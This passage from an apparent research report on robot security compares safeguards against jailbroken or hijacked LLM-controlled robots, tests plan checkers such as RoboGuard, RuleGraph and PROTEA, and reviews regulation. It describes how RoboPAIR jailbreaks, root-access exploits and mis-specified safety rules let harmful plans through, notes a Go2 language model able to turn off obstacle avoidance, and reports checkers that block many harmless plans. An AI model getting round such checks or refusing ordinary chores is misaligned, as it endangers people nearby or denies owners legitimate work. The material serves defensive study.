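| Force and speed limits in hardware | Work unless the owner rebuilds the robot | Work | Work |
| Logging | Deters owners who can't erase the log | Weak unless a copy is out of reach | Helps only if the log shows who gave the order |

Refusal training affects only requests that reach the language model, so it doesn't limit an owner with a joystick or an intruder with root access. It can stop a bystander, at least until they try a plain restatement of the request like those in the RoboPAIR tests.

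A separate check examines the planner's output before the robot moves. It can catch a harmful plan even after an attacker has jailbroken the planner, but not a joystick command that was never part of a plan. An intruder with root access could switch the check off. *Defending the Robotic Brain*, a blog post by the security company VicOne, explains that an attacker inside a robot's internal messaging system can override motor commands without attacking the model. Moving the check to a separate computer would help only if the motors rejected every command the check hadn't approved, and even then the intruder might give it a false description of the room.

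Authentication can't stop a malicious owner, who has valid credentials. It can stop some remote attackers, as Unitree's ownership check did, but not those who exploit a flaw that lets them skip the login. A voice check can block a bystander's spoken commands, but not commands written on a sign in front of the camera.

A digital signature lets a robot verify that an update came from its manufacturer. This blocks fake updates, but not attacks such as UniPwn, which exploit flaws in genuine software. Those flaws need a patch. An owner can decline to install a patch, and someone who bought a robot to program it needs to run unsigned code. In DARKNAVY's demonstration, a spoken sentence led to root access. Patches can prevent that, but a stranger could still give the robot ordinary orders.

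A small motor or a slipping clutch limits a robot's force whatever the software does, so it works against every attacker who can't change the parts. A limit set in software is weaker, because someone with root access can alter it. On the Go2, even the language model could turn off obstacle avoidance. Hardware limits also take effect at once, whereas Li and colleagues warn that a safety check can reach the right decision too late when milliseconds matter. But force limits don't prevent spying, poisoning or burns, and a limit low enough to stop a robot from hurting anyone may also stop it from lifting a shopping bag.

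Logging can deter an owner if their account appears beside each order and they can't erase the record, but it doesn't block anything by itself. An intruder with root access could delete a log on the robot, so the manufacturer would need a copy elsewhere. The log could identify a bystander only if it included sound or video, which would also record everyone else who walks past.

### How well RoboGuard checks plans

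Huang and colleagues describe several families of defence, including formal safety rules and oversight by additional language models. RoboGuard, which the five developers of RoboPAIR released in 2025, combines the two. In its first stage, a trusted language model turns general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's current surroundings. It writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. A rule about an oven might be:

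G(door open → ¬ switch on oven)

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not", so this rule means the robot must never switch on the oven while its door is open. In the second stage, an ordinary program checks the plan against these rules and, if necessary, changes it while keeping as much as possible of what the user asked for. Nobody can persuade this program to ignore a rule, but it will also enforce a rule that is wrong.

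RoboGuard's developers tested it against jailbreaks in simulation and on real robots. They reported that it cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, retested RoboGuard alongside another plan check (SafePlan) and their own method (RuleGraph). They used RoboPAIR to write attacks for the 70 harmful tasks in RoboGuard's benchmark. They also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hid one harmful step among legitimate ones. They ran every part of every system on GPT-4o and used no physical robot. The table shows their percentages as numbers of instructions.

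| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 70 | Same 70 tasks, when the attacker saw the defence's reasoning | Attacks that succeeded, of 97 | Handled correctly, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | Not tested | 97 | 0 |
| One model judging the whole plan | 3 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| RoboGuard | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| SafePlan | 2 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| RuleGraph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

RoboGuard stopped 66 of 70 attacks on its own benchmark, or about 94%. With so few attacks, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the developers' figure.

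Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a mistake in the first stage. In one case, the instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. The language model wrote a rule against switching the oven *off*, so the check accepted the plan. In another, an attacker wanted the robot to move a carbon monoxide detector away from its power outlet. RoboGuard's rules prohibited switching the detector off but not moving it, and even required it to end up on the closet shelf.

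The last column shows how these checks affect the user's legitimate work. A system handled a mixed instruction correctly only if it did all the legitimate work and none of the harm. RoboGuard managed this for 16 of the 97 instructions and let the attack through in nine. In the other 72, the harm didn't happen, but the system either refused everything or produced a faulty plan. RuleGraph did better because it splits an instruction into parts, drops the harmful ones, and plans only for the rest. The model that judges RuleGraph's plans isn't given the planner's explanation, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the verdict.

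RuleGraph had no failures in 70 attempts, but its developers ran the comparison and wrote the longer instructions themselves, and the result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. RuleGraph also completed all 40 purely harmless instructions, but its developers didn't report the same test for RoboGuard.

The third column helps show who could defeat a check. Seeing RoboGuard's rules and verdicts raised the number of successful attacks from four to seven. An owner who can inspect the software might get this information, but a stranger in a shop wouldn't. But the owner could find wording that works and publish it for strangers to use.

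### How many harmless plans PROTEA blocks

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker has already compromised the planner, through a jailbreak or tampering such as MuTRAP. It therefore checks the plan with a language model the attacker doesn't control. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. The model then judges the plan one action at a time, and after each safe action PROTEA asks it, in a second request, to update a record of where everything is. This is meant to catch harm spread over many steps, such as pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup, and later using it to serve coffee.

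The researchers tested PROTEA on plans for household chores. They started with 750 harmless plans from the VirtualHome simulator and designed 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The project's website, *PROTEA*, gives a total of 1,438 plans.

For three of the six models they tested, the paper gives recall, the share of harmful plans the check caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. It doesn't give the share of harmless plans blocked, but that can be estimated:

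f = R × (H / B) × (1/P − 1)

Here f is the share of harmless plans blocked, R is recall, P is precision, and H and B are the numbers of harmful and harmless plans. If all 750 original plans stayed in the dataset as the harmless ones, B is 750 and H is 688. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method in which the same model reads the whole plan once.

| Model | Harmful plans caught, one reading | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Harmless plans blocked, one reading (estimate) | Harmless plans blocked, PROTEA (estimate) |
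|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 3% | 26% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 7% | 39% |

On these models, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as a single reading did, but it blocked several times as many harmless plans on two of them and about twice as many on the third. Judging one action at a time led the models to flag harmless actions, such as a robot approaching a rubbish bin or turning on a light after another had gone off. The other three models did much worse with a single reading, catching between 51% and 79% of harmful plans. PROTEA helped them considerably, especially on plans with scattered harmful steps.

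False alarms matter more in a home than in this dataset, where nearly half the plans were harmful. At GPT-4o-mini's estimated false-alarm rate, a robot that did ten harmless chores a day would stop about twice a day. The owner might well turn the check off, and so lose its protection against guests. The step-by-step method is also slow. In a trial on 18 plans, it took about 25 seconds per plan with GPT-4o-mini and more than 200 seconds with Grok-3-mini.

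Altaweel and colleagues also used a real robot arm on a wheeled base, which threw a container of medicine into the bin. This showed that a robot could carry out one of the harmful plans, but it didn't measure how often PROTEA would stop it. Losing important objects was the hardest kind of harm for the models to detect, probably because throwing something away looks like tidying up.

### Comparing the benefits

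The choice of safeguard depends on who the attackers are, as the earlier invented example of a humanoid in shops and lobbies shows. With a working jailbreak, owners cause 20.4 units of harm a year, remote attackers 4 and bystanders 16, for a total of 40.4. The table shows how much of this harm each of three safeguards would remove if the manufacturer added it alone.

| Safeguard | Assumed effect | Harm removed |
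|---|---|---|
| Plan check | Stops 94% of the harm that jailbreaks add | 9.8 |
| Security patches | Stop every remote attacker | 4 |
| Hardware force limit | Halves the severity of every injury | 20.2 |

The force limit removes the most harm because it also reduces the harm that owners cause with the joystick. But the ranking could easily change. If a flaw in the manufacturer's cloud service let in 100 remote attackers instead of five, patches would remove 80 units of harm. If the harm were spying rather than injury, the force limit would remove none of it. People who disagree about which safeguards to prioritize may therefore agree about how each one works but expect different attackers.

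### Whether refusals are useless

Refusals can stop misuse by people who have no joystick or SDK, which includes most people who speak to a robot in a shop or a care home. Sceptics object that refusals do no good because owners can get around them, and this is largely right about a malicious owner who has either tool.

Many owners also ask for something dangerous by mistake. A model that detects the hazard, such as the *Salmonella* culture in Alt's tests, protects these owners.

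Refusals can also make logs more useful. If someone asks a robot to block a fire exit, is refused, and then asks for the same movement without saying why, the log is evidence of intent. Some people may give up after the first refusal, though nobody has measured how many do so with robots.

The objection is stronger as an argument about where to spend money. If refusals fail whenever someone rewords a request, spending more on them may do less good than adding a plan check, which judges the proposed actions. The false alarms and the failures to notice discarded keys and wallets suggest that a plan check still has trouble when the actions look ordinary. It makes sense to use both refusals and a plan check on a robot that strangers can command.

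### What laws and standards cover

Most rules for AI-controlled machines were written for cars and drones, according to Perlo and colleagues, who reviewed American, British and EU policy in 2025. None of the rules they describe requires a robot to check who is speaking to it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023 as an update to a 2006 law, comes closest to a general safety law for robots. It covers machines with varying levels of autonomy and deals with materials, emergency stops and the risk of trapping someone inside a machine. Manufacturers must have machines tested for compliance. It also bars machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. That rule could limit the harm from all three attackers if the manufacturer enforces the boundary somewhere a jailbreak or an intruder can't change it. But a general-purpose home robot has no single task, and its movement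 space may be the whole house.

The regulation requires manufacturers to keep data about safety-related decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. Perlo and colleagues call these requirements contradictory, although keeping the data for a year would satisfy both. If the records show where each order came from, they could help investigators trace any of the three attackers.

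The rules most relevant to remote attackers concern cybersecurity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components, so it addresses the kind of flaw behind UniPwn more directly than it addresses jailbreaks. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 already cover cybersecurity in road vehicles. Perlo and colleagues think these are also relevant to mobile robots, which may have to work without a trusted network. They also report that China announced rules for over-the-air updates to autonomous vehicles, because an update can contain bugs or conceal defects.

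Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) mostly deal with physical safety. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482:2025 covers service robots, including how they should handle unreliable sensors. In May 2025, ISO announced plans for a standard on humanoids. Such a standard matters because cutting the power in an emergency may make a balancing robot fall on someone. A standard for safe stopping would reduce injuries whether or not an attacker gave the order, but it would not restrict who can command the robot.

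Rules for drones could be a model for dealing with owners. The EU makes a remote pilot responsible for each flight, and the United States requires drones to broadcast their identity and location. A similar broadcast from a humanoid could help police find the owner of a robot that had hurt someone. The broadcast would be less useful if a guest had given the order, and an intruder with root access might be able to fake it.

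The GDPR, the data protection law in the EU and UK, limits how organisations collect and use personal information. It could restrict a manufacturer that gathers video from people's homes, but it was written with little thought for a robot that films strangers as it walks past. Perlo and colleagues point out that it is unclear how those strangers could opt out or find out who has the recording.

### The proposals of Perlo and colleagues

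Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to certify AI-controlled robots before the public can use them. Each robot would come with a model card stating how its model was trained, how it did on safety tests, and where it may operate. Requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. Audits could enforce the system, and a national laboratory or private testers could do the checking. A stricter version would allow only robots that are quantifiably proven safe. The failures of today's plan checks suggest this would exclude most robots that take open-ended orders.

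One proposal is that certification tests should cover jailbreaks and cybersecurity as well as mechanical reliability. This would help most against bystanders and remote attackers. Certifiers would also need to record who can reach the model and what else those people can do with the robot, since attack success rates don't measure either.

The group also wants industry standards to require "black boxes" that record a robot's sensor data and, if possible, its reasoning in the minutes before an accident. It acknowledges that these recordings would threaten privacy and give attackers something new to steal. The reasoning would be particularly useful after a suspected jailbreak, because it could show whether the harmful command came from the planner or someone sent it by another route.

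Their other proposals include more safety research, help for workers whom robots replace, and clearer rules on liability. When a robot hurts someone, the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer and the manufacturer might all share the blame. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. A similar rule for robots would give companies a reason to guard against strangers and intruders, but it could be unfair to the company if an owner had deliberately removed the safeguards.

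Perlo and colleagues also want lawmakers to decide when a manufacturer is responsible for failing to offer a safety update. For a flaw like UniPwn, such a rule would hold the company best able to fix it responsible for delay. Jailbreaks are harder to cover this way because no update can fully fix them. Under a workable rule, responsibility might depend on whether the manufacturer had tested the robot against known attacks and limited what a stranger's order could make it do.
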